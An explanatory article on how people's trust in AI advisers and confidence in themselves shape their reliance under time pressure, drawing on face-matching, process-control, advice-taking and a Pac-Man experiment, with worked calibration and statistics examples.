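# Self-confidence and trust in AI systems under time pressure

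## What do trust, self-confidence, reliance and time pressure mean?

Many people now make decisions with an AI system that gives a verdict or recommendation, and the person makes the final choice. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, examine how people use this advice, including when they have to choose quickly. The researchers measure how sure people are of themselves, how well they expect the AI to perform and how often they follow its advice, and compare these measures with how often the AI is right. The terms are everyday words, and some of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from researchers using the same word for different things.

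Trust, self-confidence, reliance and time pressure all play a part at passport control. An officer compares a passport photo with the traveller at the desk. A facial recognition system also compares the two faces. It computes a similarity score, checks it against a threshold, and shows "same person" or "different people" on the screen. The officer may accept or overrule this verdict. Other travellers are waiting in the queue, and *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) cites targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger.

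Both the officer and the system make mistakes. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, put human error on this task at 10 to 20% under ideal conditions, even among professionals. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers who compared photos with the people presenting them accepted 14% of the fraudulent photos. The best systems outperform most people on sharp images but are less accurate on dim or blurred ones. A system's reliability, meaning how often it is right, is therefore specific to a task. Small error rates also add up. London's Heathrow Airport handled over 235,000 international travellers a day in July 2023, and Kokje and colleagues calculate that a 2% error rate there would mean about 4,700 misidentified people a day.

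### Trust and reliance

Trust is the officer's belief or expectation that the system will perform well. Reliance is what the officer does with the system's verdict, which may be to follow, weigh or reject it. Because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, researchers measure trust by asking officers and reliance by observing them. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) made this distinction in a review that later work still builds on. In its account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the system, and that intention becomes behaviour as far as circumstances allow.

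Time pressure can prevent people from relying on a system they trust. If the officer trusts the system completely, but its verdict takes eight seconds to appear and a supervisor is hurrying everyone along, the officer may decide without it. Lee and See mention that operators may trust automation and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it. People can also rely on a system they don't trust much. At the end of a double shift, an officer who thinks the system is mediocre may accept every verdict because checking takes effort. An observer who saw only this behaviour would wrongly conclude that the officer trusted the system a great deal.

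In experiments, trust and reliance do not always change by the same amount. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies. In one, by Klingbeil and colleagues, participants' reliance fell less than their trust ratings after they saw the AI make errors. In another, by Fahnenstich and colleagues, framing the task as riskier changed participants' reported trust more than their behaviour. Six studies are few, but they show that a trust questionnaire cannot replace a record of behaviour.

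The same officer's trust can also vary from day to day. Hoff and Bashir's (2015) review of 127 studies, also titled *Trust in automation*, divides this variation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which the officer already has on the first day of the job. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, and Fike and colleagues count time pressure among these. Learned trust comes from experience with the system, such as seeing it flag a colleague as an impostor. On this account, a long queue could change an officer's trust even if the system's reliability stayed the same.

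### Two kinds of self-confidence

The officer also has beliefs about their own performance. In an early experiment, Lee and Moray had participants run a pasteurisation plant, then asked them "How much did you trust the automatic controller of the steam pump?" and a matching question about their confidence in doing the job themselves. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, recommend reading such answers together, since reliance does not always change when trust does, and a difference in self-confidence may be the reason.

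Self-confidence covers two beliefs that are easily confused when a single question is used to measure both. Decision confidence is how sure the officer is that a particular answer is right, such as that this traveller is the person in the photo. Self-efficacy is the officer's belief that they can do this kind of task well in general. A veteran with high self-efficacy may have almost no decision confidence when the photo is nine years old and the traveller has since grown a beard. A trainee who doubts their ability to match faces can still be certain that a 60-year-old traveller is not the 20-year-old in the passport photo.

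The wording and timing of a study's question determine which belief it measures. Hua and colleagues had participants label every answer "definitely", "probably" or "guess", which captures decision confidence. Kokje and colleagues asked for one rating of "confidence in your decisions" after each block of trials. That rating falls between decision confidence and self-efficacy, since it summarises many answers but still refers to answers already given. Measuring self-efficacy itself requires a question about ability, which people may answer using poor evidence. For example, White and colleagues found that length of experience did not predict accuracy, though an officer might reasonably cite years of service as evidence of ability.

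### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a person's stated belief in the AI or in themselves matches the actual rate of success. An officer who thinks the system is right 90% of the time when it is right 70% of the time is miscalibrated by 20 percentage points. People can also underrate a system. Kokje and colleagues labelled the same face recognition software as 95% accurate in one condition and 70% accurate in another, while its true accuracy stayed near 93%. A participant who believed the lower label would have underrated the software by about 23 percentage points.

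Self-confidence can fail to match accuracy in the same way. In a study by Hua and colleagues, participants who judged faces without help were right 73.9% of the time when they answered "definitely" and 57.1% of the time when they answered "guess". Their confidence was informative, because surer answers were more often correct. But they were still wrong about one time in four when they answered "definitely", which is more often than most people would expect from that word.

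Calibration concerns an overall rate, but the officer decides about one traveller at a time. Each piece of advice is right or wrong, and the officer follows or rejects it, which gives four outcomes. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. An officer who follows a false "same person" admits an impostor, while one who follows a false "different people" detains an honest traveller, so overreliance can have very different consequences.

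Discrimination means following the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Two imaginary officers each see 100 of the AI's verdicts, 70 of which are right. Both believe the AI is right 90% of the time, and both follow it 80 times.

| Advice | Officer's response | Result | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows | Correct answer | 68 | 56 |
| Right | Rejects | Underreliance | 2 | 14 |
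| Wrong | Follows | Overreliance | 12 | 24 |
| Wrong | Rejects | Correct answer | 18 | 6 |

Officer A follows 97% of the system's right verdicts and 40% of its wrong ones, and ends with 86 correct answers. Officer B follows 80% of both, without distinguishing right verdicts from wrong ones, and ends with 62 correct answers, fewer than the system would have got alone. The two officers have the same miscalibrated trust and follow the system equally often. The difference between them shows only when right and wrong verdicts are counted separately.

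Good calibration does not guarantee discrimination either. A third officer might know that the system is right exactly 70% of the time and therefore follow 70% of its verdicts, picked at random. Knowing the overall rate helps this officer little, because they cannot tell which verdicts to doubt. They would follow 49 of the 70 right verdicts and reject 9 of the 30 wrong ones, for 58 correct answers.

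When a question has only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right one. If there are more options, a person can reject wrong advice and still be wrong, as when a doctor rightly dismisses the AI's diagnosis but then chooses another incorrect one. When the answer is a number, people can also follow advice partly. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice, which ranges from 0 (no movement toward the AI's figure) to 1 (full adoption).

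### One-step and two-step procedures

To count these outcomes, an experimenter has to know what "following" means. In a one-step procedure, the person sees the task and the AI's answer together and answers once. Kokje and colleagues used this procedure, showing the two faces and the software's prediction on the screen at the same time. In a two-step procedure, the person answers alone, then sees the AI's answer, then gives a final answer. Of the 22 studies examined in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used the two-step procedure and four used the one-step procedure, with some using both.

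If an officer and the system both say "same person" in a one-step procedure, the record doesn't show whether the officer deferred to the system or recognised the face unaided. A two-step procedure is preferred because the officer's first answer, given before seeing the system's, separates these cases. It also splits each of the four outcomes in two, according to whether the person was right to begin with. A simple count of wrong advice followed treats an officer who abandons a correct answer for the system's wrong one the same as an officer who made the system's mistake from the start, although only the first was led astray.

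However, the two-step procedure has a drawback for studying time pressure. It makes people form and state their own judgment before they see any advice, which a rushed officer with the verdict already on the screen may never do. Either answer can also have a deadline. A deadline on the first answer weakens the judgment that the person brings to the AI's advice, while a deadline on the final answer leaves less time to weigh that advice.

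### Time pressure and its measure

Time pressure means having less time than the task would take, or feeling that one has. A deadline alone does not create it. Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello (2015), in *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, compared three models of how the feeling depends on the time required and the time available. One model uses the ratio of the two times and another their difference. The model that fitted best takes the shortfall as a share of the time required. Peta Masters and colleagues give the formula in a chapter of *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026):

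TP = J((Tr − Ta) / Tr)

Here TP is the felt time pressure, Tr the time required and Ta the time available. J is a monotonic function that converts the result to the participants' rating scale, for example 0 to 10.

Hua and colleagues report that people in no hurry usually take five to six seconds to decide whether faces match. If the task needs six seconds and the officer has two, the shortfall is four seconds. Dividing it by the time required gives 4/6, or 0.67. With five seconds available, the fraction drops to 0.17, and with ten it is negative because there is time to spare. Dividing by the time required matters when tasks differ in length. A four-second shortfall gives a fraction of only 0.07 in a one-minute task, whereas under the plain difference model that task would be as pressing as the six-second one.

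The fraction equals 1 − Ta/Tr, so it ranks any set of tasks in the same order as the ratio model, and its better fit must come from how the ratings are spaced. The evidence is also limited, because the 197 participants read descriptions of tasks and rated how much pressure they would feel, rather than doing the tasks under a time limit.

By this measure the passport target looks generous, because forty seconds is several times what the face comparison needs. If officers feel rushed, the cause must be the rest of the job, such as reading the document and questioning the traveller, or the queue itself. An analysis that counted only the comparison as the time required would show no time pressure.

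In experiments, too, a time limit does not always create time pressure. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, Van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020) gave medical students and clinicians three, six or nine minutes to search the medical literature for the answer to a clinical question. In earlier work, such searches took about six minutes on average, with a standard deviation of about three, so the researchers expected the limits to create time pressure on 84%, 50% and 16% of the questions respectively. After each question, they also asked participants whether they had had enough time. For 36% of the questions analysed, participants said they had had more than enough, although every question had a limit and a visible countdown.

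People can also feel time pressure simply because they believe they have too little time. *Perceived time pressure and the Iowa Gambling Task* describes an experiment in which people played a card game and learned by trial and error which decks pay. Participants who were told that the allotted time was usually too short did significantly worse than those who were told it was usually sufficient. A careful study therefore records both how much time people had and how pressed they felt.

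### Where the pressure comes from

A limit on viewing reduces the evidence people have. For example, the faces vanish after two seconds, but the person can then answer without a time limit. Van der Vegt and colleagues used this kind of limit, ending the search when time ran out and moving participants to a screen where they entered their answers. A limit on answering keeps the faces in view but reduces the time for deliberation. Hua and colleagues note that both methods lower people's unaided accuracy at matching faces. The two methods may still affect reliance differently. Someone who barely saw the faces has a weak opinion but plenty of time to consider the AI's, whereas someone with two seconds to respond may have seen enough but have no time to ask whether the AI could be wrong.

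When time pressure comes from workload, individual decisions have no deadline. An officer who has to process sixty travellers in an hour may spend three minutes on one doubtful passport and make up the time on the next few. Accepting the AI system's verdict without checking it saves time for other cases, which gives the officer a reason to rely on the system even where their own judgment would have been good.

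A prompt from the AI can also expire, as when a navigation system suggests a new route and withdraws the suggestion after ten seconds. The AI then both gives the advice and creates the time pressure. Masters and colleagues, who study deception, describe how sellers use "time-limited" offers to get people to act before they think. An expiring prompt need not be a trick, since a suggestion to take the next exit is useless once the car has passed it. But it does make reliance harder to measure. If the prompt disappears while the driver is still reading it, an analyst may see in the log that the driver did not follow the advice and count this as a rejection, even though the driver had not yet decided.

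## How do trust and self-confidence decide reliance, and what should a shortage of time change?

Someone who can either follow an AI or use their own judgment has to compare how good they think the AI is with how good they think they are. The best-known account of this comparison comes from John Lee and Neville Moray, who studied the operators of automated plants in the early 1990s. They hypothesized that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the job themselves, and otherwise work by hand. An operator may therefore hand over to a controller they consider mediocre because they think even less of their own skill, and an expert may ignore a controller they rate highly because they have more confidence in themselves.

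A deadline usually makes people worse at a task, which gives them a reason to doubt themselves. If their self-confidence drops below their trust in the AI, the hypothesis predicts that they will turn to it even though their opinion of it has not changed.

### The pasteurisation plant

In Lee and Moray's simulated plant, operators ran two pumps and a heater and could set each to automatic or manual control. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments with the plant from Lee's doctoral research under Moray. In the first, trust changed with a delay, and the effect of a fault spread over several trials. For the second, Lee fitted a time-series model, which predicts an operator's current behavior partly from earlier trials. Trust and self-confidence, together with each operator's standing bias, explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance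 in how much operators used each automatic controller. A third experiment with different faults gave similar results, and the biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation.

Those percentages don't measure how well the simple rule predicts reliance by itself. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) explains that use of the automation depended on the difference between trust and self-confidence, but also on the operator's previous use of it and individual bias. Previous use and bias would predict much of the behaviour without the trust and self-confidence ratings.

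*Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) also reports behaviour that the rule does not predict. Operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when disturbances spoiled their manual control. The rest carried on by hand, even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Effort was not the reason, because both options took the same number of keystrokes. Under the rule, they should have switched to automatic unless their self-confidence survived the failures.

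Part of the explanation may be that operators can't always see how well the automation performs. Gao and Lee point out that people can judge some automation, such as a photocopier's sorting function, only while using it. Someone who has switched it off gets no evidence that it now works better than they do. But if an AI shows its answer on every case, people can track its record even while they ignore its advice.

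Gao and Lee turned the hypothesis into a simulation. Its core is a subtraction:

P = T − SC

Here T is trust, SC is self-confidence and P is the preference for automation. The operator switches to automatic control when P rises above a threshold θ and to manual control when P falls below −θ. When P is between these two values, the operator stays in the current mode.

Suppose an operator with a self-confidence of 0.8 fully trusts a controller (T = 1), and the controller's performance suddenly drops to 0.4. With the values Gao and Lee chose to fit their data, each update moves trust halfway toward the performance the operator perceives, and θ is 0.27. If the operator sees the drop clearly and nothing else disturbs the ratings, trust falls to 0.70, 0.55 and then 0.475 over three updates, while P falls to −0.10, −0.25 and then −0.325. The operator stops using the automation at the third update,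 when P first drops below −θ, although trust was already below self-confidence at the first.

The simulation accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in reliance among 24 people who ran a version of the plant. Most of them used the automation for a whole trial or not at all, and the simulated operators behaved similarly. The simulated operators had a 61% chance of using the automation when trust equalled self-confidence, 95% when trust was 0.5 higher, and 11% when it was 0.5 lower. The 61% reflects a bias toward automation, but the operators who let the plant fail had persisted with manual control, so the direction of the bias can vary.

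The model can also represent time pressure through the threshold, θ. In the decision theory that Gao and Lee extended, θ rises with the time available, so people with a short deadline act on a smaller difference. With a threshold of 0.05, the operator in the example would abandon the failing controller at the first update, but would also abandon a sound one after a chance dip in trust. Gao and Lee set no time limit and kept θ constant, so their data don't test this prediction. If it is right, a deadline could change reliance without changing trust or self-confidence.

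### Advice that people can mix with their own judgment

A plant operator chooses between two modes of control, but someone with an alarm or an AI adviser can combine its advice with their own judgment of the case, which makes a harder test for the hypothesis. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, set up such a test with 80 students who inspected products on a screen. Each product was a picture of vertical bars, and faulty products differed from intact ones in average bar length. The students judged 60 pictures alone and then, after practice with an aid, 200 with its help. The aid showed a red "sort out" or a green "pass" one second after each picture appeared.

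The aid was right 90% of the time for half the students and 70% of the time for the other half. Wiczorek and Meyer had adjusted the pictures so that students' accuracy without the aid would fall between the two. Half of each group also learned after every answer whether it was correct. If the hypothesis was right, students with the better aid should have followed it, and students with the worse one should have done the task themselves and performed as well as before.

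The table converts Wiczorek and Meyer's signal detection scores into approximate percentages of correct answers, for someone with no leaning toward either answer.

| Aid | Aid alone | Students alone | Together, no feedback | Together, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 90% | 81% | 84% | 89% |
| Worse | 70% | 81% | 79% | 79% |

Without feedback, students with the better aid did not do significantly better than students working alone. Feedback brought those with the better aid close to its accuracy. Students with the worse aid followed some of its advice and did significantly worse than students working alone, and feedback made no difference.

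The ratings fit the hypothesis only in part. After practice, the students' trust in the better aid averaged 3.35 on a five-point scale, about the same as their self-confidence at 3.48, even though the aid made roughly half as many errors. With ratings this close, one would expect students to rely on the aid only partly. But trust in the worse aid was only 2.53, clearly below self-confidence, and students relied on it anyway. Students with more trust followed the green cues more (r = 0.31), but not the red ones. Self-confidence did not predict how much students followed either cue. Wiczorek and Meyer no longer think overconfidence is the main reason people neglect good aids. They suspect that the students treated the job as teamwork and gave weight to both their own judgment and the aid's, regardless of how good each was.

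This result counts seriously against the hypothesis, but the test has weak points. A 3 for trust may not mean the same chance of being right as a 3 for self-confidence. Each self-confidence rating also covered a whole block of answers, so it could not show whether a student was sure about one picture and unsure about the next.

In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report a larger role for self-confidence. In their experiment, people's confidence in themselves, rather than in the AI, directed their decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. They also describe a vicious cycle in which people blame themselves for errors that a poor AI led them into and keep relying on it.

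*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) reports that confidence in the AI and self-confidence both predicted whether people asked for its advice. The 200 participants planned four events, such as a dinner party and a staff retreat, and could ask for a plan that ChatGPT had written. They asked on 81% of occasions. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of asking by about five, and the same increase in self-confidence divided them by about five. These equal and opposite effects would be expected if reliance depended on trust minus self-confidence. Once people had the advice, the two beliefs predicted little about how they used it. A one-standard-deviation increase in either changed the similarity between the participant's plan and the AI's by only 0.02 or 0.03 on a scale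 from 0 to 1.

The hypothesis therefore seems to describe how people decide whether to call on a machine better than how they use advice they have already been given. It comes from research on process control. *The dynamics of trust* compared automation with human partners in two simulated control tasks. Trust was related to how operators allocated work with both automation and human partners, but more weakly with human partners.

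Besides competing with trust, self-confidence may make trust more responsive to reliability. Rittenberg and colleagues had people work with automation whose reliability either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50% over 300 trials. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) reports that trust declined in both groups but changed more with reliability among the more self-confident people. Perhaps people who are sure of their own answer are better able to tell when a disagreement is the machine's mistake, though this would help only where self-confidence reflects skill.

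Holland and colleagues then ran a similar experiment with a two-step procedure, in which eighty people judged whether an image held more blue or orange squares. Trust and self-confidence stayed flat in both groups. Reliance, measured as how often people gave way when the automation disagreed with them, rose when reliability increased and fell when it decreased. Neither change was significant on its own, but the difference between the two groups was.

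If reliance depended only on the gap between trust and self-confidence, it should not have changed. One possible explanation, which requires no change in either attitude, is that a highly reliable system disagrees with people mainly when they are wrong. They often feel unsure in those cases, so they defer to the system more.

### Self-confidence moves toward the AI's

Taking the difference between trust and self-confidence makes most sense if each can change independently. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that an AI can change how sure people are of their own answers. They asked 270 people to use facts such as age, education and occupation to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone, and rated their confidence in each decision as a percentage. When working with the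 AI, they gave this rating before seeing its answer to the case. The AI was right on 80% of its cases, and its reported confidence averaged 80.4%. Participants working alone were right about 64% of the time.

During the middle stage, participants' average decision confidence moved closer to the AI's. In the last stage, without the AI, it moved partway back but was still closer than at the start. This lasting effect was clear only among participants who received no feedback. Among those told after each case whether they were right, the last stage did not differ significantly from the first. It made no detectable difference whether the AI advised participants, shared the decision with them or decided while they watched.

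Accuracy did not change, so the shift made most people's calibration worse. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving toward 80% took their confidence further from their actual accuracy. At the start, more accurate participants were slightly more confident (r = 0.17), but this correlation was close to zero in the later stages.

Li and colleagues had no group that went through all three stages without an AI, so practice may explain some of the change. However, they note that some people who began more confident than the AI became less confident, so a general boost in confidence can't explain all of the change. Extreme scores also tend to move back toward the middle anyway, which may account for some of that decline.

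In a second study, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to receive the AI's advice or not, and those who received it became more confident in both the AI and themselves. People's self-confidence can also change when they compare themselves with an AI. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, Reich and Teeny (2025) report that the effect of creative work on people's self-confidence at the same task depends on whether they believe an AI or a human peer made it.

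When someone works with an AI under a deadline, their self-confidence rating may therefore reflect both the time pressure and the AI's stated confidence. The deadline gives them a reason to feel less sure, but if the AI keeps reporting 80% confidence, their own rating may stay closer to 80% than their hurried performance warrants.

### When a person with little time should follow the AI

A traditional engineering rule for dividing work between people and machines is to give each function to the most capable agent, human or machine. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) lists it among several. Wiczorek and Meyer apply the same idea to alarms. If all errors are equally serious and a person has to choose one source for a whole series of cases, they should follow the AI when it is more likely to be right than they would be in the time available.

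A simple model shows how this depends on time. Imagine someone choosing between two answers who takes in small samples of evidence at a steady rate and adds them up. Each sample points toward the right answer on average, but with random noise. Gao and Lee start from a random walk of this kind, although theirs describes a preference for automatic or manual control. If one sample has mean d and standard deviation σ, the sum of n samples has mean nd and standard deviation σ√n. The person is right when the sum falls on the correct side of zero, which has probability Φ(d√n/σ). Φ is the normal distribution function, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Because n grows in proportion to the time t, this becomes

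accuracy = Φ(k√t)

where k is larger when the evidence is clearer or the person takes it in faster.

In a hypothetical example, a person who is right 80% of the time after 10 seconds has k ≈ 0.266, because Φ(0.842) = 0.80 and 0.842/√10 ≈ 0.266. The formula then gives an accuracy of about 72% at 5 seconds and 65% at 2 seconds. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the person is equally accurate at about 6.4 seconds, since Φ(0.674) = 0.75 and (0.674/0.266)² ≈ 6.4. The person should follow the AI when they have less time than that and their own judgment when they have more.

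The crossing point depends heavily on both the person and the AI. For the same person, it comes at about 2 seconds with an AI that is right 65% of the time, and at about 23 seconds with one that is right 90% of the time. A weaker colleague, who is right only 70% of the time after 10 seconds, should follow the 75% AI whenever the deadline is shorter than about 16 seconds. If both people have 10 seconds, the weaker one should follow that AI and the stronger one should rely on their own judgment.

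The curve is plausible only for short times. At one minute it gives an accuracy of 98%, which nobody will reach on a blurred passport photo however long they look. Gao and Lee consider such unbounded growth suitable for simple, quick decisions and prefer a version that levels off for longer ones. If a person's accuracy levels off below the AI's, extra time will never make their own judgment the better choice.

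Suppose an experimenter cuts the deadline from 10 seconds to 5. The person's self-confidence falls from 80% to 72%, and they switch from always keeping their own answer when the AI disagrees to always taking the AI's. Both changes are correct by the benchmark, even though they could look like a needless loss of confidence followed by overreliance. A colleague of equal skill whose self-confidence stays at 80% is now overconfident by 8 percentage points. If they therefore keep their own answers, they will be about 3 points less accurate than the AI.

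People can rely more on an AI and feel less self-confident under time pressure without being miscalibrated. To call either change a mistake, a researcher needs to know how accurate the person is at each deadline and how reliable the AI is. Trust in the AI should usually stay the same, because a person's deadline does not alter the AI's accuracy. Someone who rightly expects the AI to be correct 75% of the time should expect the same when rushed, unless the AI also has less time or the urgent cases are harder.

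### Single cases, checking, costs and shared errors

The rule so far treats all cases alike, but people are surer of some answers than others. They could instead keep their own answer when their decision confidence is above the AI's 75% and take the AI's answer when it is below. In the model, the further the sum of evidence is from zero, the more confidence it justifies, so we can calculate how often people would keep their own answer and how often they would take the AI's. The table assumes that the person's confidence is perfectly calibrated and that the AI's errors are independent of theirs.

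| Time | Own accuracy | Cases that justify more than 75% confidence | Accuracy with the case-by-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 65% | 17% | 76% |
| 5 s | 72% | 44% | 79% |
| 10 s | 80% | 64% | 84% |

The abrupt change at 6.4 seconds disappears. A person with less time should defer on more cases, but they should still overrule the AI on some cases at 2 seconds and defer to it on many at 10 seconds. Even a weak adviser can be useful. Wiczorek and Meyer argue that students should have ignored the 70% aid, but ideal use of it would have raised their accuracy from 81% to about 84% if its errors were independent of theirs. They scored 79%, so their mistake may have been to follow it on the wrong pictures.

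How well the case-by-case rule works depends on how well calibrated the confidence is. Li and colleagues used a version of the rule in one condition, taking the final answer from whichever had the higher stated confidence, the participant or the AI. Participants with worse calibration tended to have less accurate joint answers (r = −0.43). Some researchers therefore try to train people to calibrate their self-confidence.

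Consulting the AI also takes time. With 8 seconds, the person in the example would be right 77% of the time alone, slightly more often than the AI. If reading and weighing the advice takes 2 of those seconds, the person's own accuracy drops to 74%, slightly below the AI's. The person would then do better to defer, even though deciding alone from the start would have been more accurate. Distrust can use up more time, since the operators in Lee's fourth plant experiment monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it.

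People may check very little even without a deadline. Colombatto and colleagues secretly removed one important step from each of the AI's event plans. The step appeared in 30% of the plans that people wrote without asking for advice, but in only 15% of the plans by people who had asked.

When some errors are worse than others, it can be better to rely on whoever is right less often. In an invented example, half of 100 patients need urgent care. An AI misjudges 25 patients: it misses 20 urgent cases and sends 5 people to emergency care unnecessarily. A hurried nurse misjudges 28, missing 8 urgent cases and sending 20 people unnecessarily. If a missed case is five times as bad as an unnecessary one, the AI's errors do 105 units of harm and the nurse's do 60, so the nurse should decide. Sheridan and Parasuraman, whose analysis Gao and Lee describe, compare people and automation by expected value,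 which takes such differences in harm into account.

A person and an AI may make the same mistakes, for instance because a bad photograph misleads both. Suppose the person is right 72% of the time and the AI 75%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 7% of cases, and an answer they agree on is right 89% of the time. If their accuracies stay the same but both are wrong on 20% of cases, an answer they agree on is right only 77% of the time.

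Working with an AI may increase this overlap. *The Confidence Equation*, in the *Journal of Management Studies*, summarises six credit-rating studies in which people gave a first estimate before they saw the AI's advice. Over three sessions, these first estimates moved closer to the AI's, and accuracy improved. But a first estimate that already leans toward the AI's is a weaker check on the AI. With the larger overlap in the example, a rushed person who accepts every answer they and the AI agree on will be wrong on almost one in four of those answers.

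## Does urgency lower self-confidence or change trust in the AI?

If people weigh their trust in an AI against their confidence in themselves, a deadline could make them rely on the AI more simply by making them doubt themselves. In *Trust the AI, Doubt Yourself*, Shajari, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of whether this doubt occurs. They conclude that urgent requests from an AI can reduce people's self-confidence without reducing their trust in the AI, but the experiment had only 30 participants and its design supports a narrower conclusion.

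### Pac-Man with an agent that asks for advice

The participants were computing students at McMaster University in Canada, from senior undergraduates to doctoral students. Each played the arcade game Pac-Man alone for five minutes, then filled in a questionnaire about AI agents in general. Next, an AI agent took over the controls. Shajari and colleagues had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. About every 50 steps, the agent prompted the participant to choose which way to go by pressing a direction key. The final score combined the solo and joint games, and the highest scorer won a book.

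The joint game had two five-minute rounds. In one, participants could take as long as they liked to give advice. In the other, the agent disregarded them after five seconds. Fifteen students played the unlimited round first and fifteen played the timed round first. At the end, they filled in a second questionnaire about this particular agent and the effects of time pressure.

Here the agent decides and the person advises, which reverses the roles at passport control. Trust therefore means expecting the agent to play well, and a student who loses self-confidence may be doubting their value as an adviser.

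One item on the second questionnaire stated that the participant's self-confidence had decreased. The two groups answered it very differently.

| Self-confidence had decreased | Unlimited round first | Timed round first |
|---|---|---|
| Disagree | 12 | 4 |
| Neutral | 3 | 3 |
| Agree | 0 | 8 |

If the order of the rounds made no difference, we would expect each group to have 8 "disagree", 3 "neutral" and 4 "agree" responses. A chi-square test squares the gap between each actual and expected count, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results. The two "disagree" cells contribute 2 each, the "neutral" cells nothing and the "agree" cells 4 each, so χ² = 12.00. Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about once in 400 experiments (p ≈ 0.002). Cramér's V, which measures the strength of an association from 0 to 1, is √(12/30) = 0.63. All three figures match the published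 ones.

The chi-square test is a poor approximation when expected counts are below about five, as they are in four of these six cells. An exact test avoids this problem. If the eight "agree" answers were distributed at random among the 30 students, the probability that all eight would come from the group that played the timed round first is C(15,8)/C(30,8) = 6,435/5,852,925, or 0.0011. Adding the probability that all eight would come from the other group gives p ≈ 0.002 again.

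The difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. In a group of 15 people, 8 "agree" answers are compatible with a true rate from 27% to 79%, and zero "agree" answers are compatible with a true rate of up to 22%.

### Urgency or order?

The design is a bigger problem than the statistics. Every student played both rounds and answered the questionnaire once, after the second. If a timed round lowered self-confidence by the same amount whether it came first or second, both groups would lose the same amount and their scores would not differ. The difference that Shajari and colleagues found must therefore come from the order of the rounds. They partly accept this, and attribute the loss to "unprepared urgency", a deadline that people face before they have got to know the agent.

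Assessing the effect of urgency in either order requires looking at all 30 students together. Eight agreed that their self-confidence had decreased and 16 disagreed, and Shajari and colleagues find no general decline. This result is hard to interpret because nobody played without a deadline. Some students might have lost self-confidence even after ten minutes of unhurried play with an agent that kept interrupting them.

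Researchers often give half their participants the conditions in the opposite order, so that the effects of practice and tiredness cancel out when they compare each person's two ratings. This works only if each person gives a rating after each condition.

The timing of the questionnaire makes the result more puzzling. Students who played the timed round last answered straight after it, and none reported a loss of self-confidence. More than half of those who played it first reported a loss, although they had just had five unhurried minutes. If time pressure lowered self-confidence only briefly, the group that played the timed round last should have reported more losses. Perhaps a bad start lowered self-confidence and the relaxed round didn't restore it. Or perhaps the relaxed round went so much better that students realized how badly the timed one had gone. They judged the change from memory,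 so their answers can't show which explanation is right.

Shajari and colleagues conjecture that the unlimited round let students see what they contributed to the joint game and value themselves accordingly. Students who started with the deadline lacked this experience. The pressure may have challenged their belief that they were useful partners, and they may have thought less of themselves to relieve cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Shajari and colleagues also suggest that time pressure amplifies anxiety about what AI can do. They consider both explanations plausible, but the experiment doesn't test either.

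A simpler explanation is lack of practice. Students who started with the timed round had to learn what the agent was asking and how to answer within the five-second limit. They may have missed more prompts or given worse advice, in which case a drop in self-confidence would have been accurate. The agent also went on without them each time they missed a prompt, which could have been discouraging. A count of missed prompts in each group would help test this explanation, but Shajari and colleagues don't give one.

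A five-second limit also creates more time pressure for people who lack practice. Someone who needs seven seconds to pick a direction because the prompt is new to them is two seconds short, or 29% of the time required, while someone who needs only two seconds has time to spare. The limit could therefore have put real pressure on the students who faced it first and almost none on the others.

Shajari and colleagues name several limits of their study. Computing students know AI tools better than most people do. A validated questionnaire would have measured self-efficacy better than single agree-or-disagree items. People also tend to agree with questionnaire statements and to give answers that make them look good. The researchers tried to counter this by mixing positive and negative statements and keeping responses anonymous.

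### Trust in the agent

At the end, 11 of the 15 students who had played the timed round first agreed that they trusted the agent, as did 10 of the 15 who had played it last. Shajari and colleagues conclude that urgency has no substantial effect on trust, but the groups were too small to establish that. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 26 percentage points lower to 39 points higher among those who played the timed round first, so even a fairly large effect of order could have gone undetected. Everyone had also played a timed round by then, so this comparison, like the one for self-confidence, doesn't isolate the effect of urgency.

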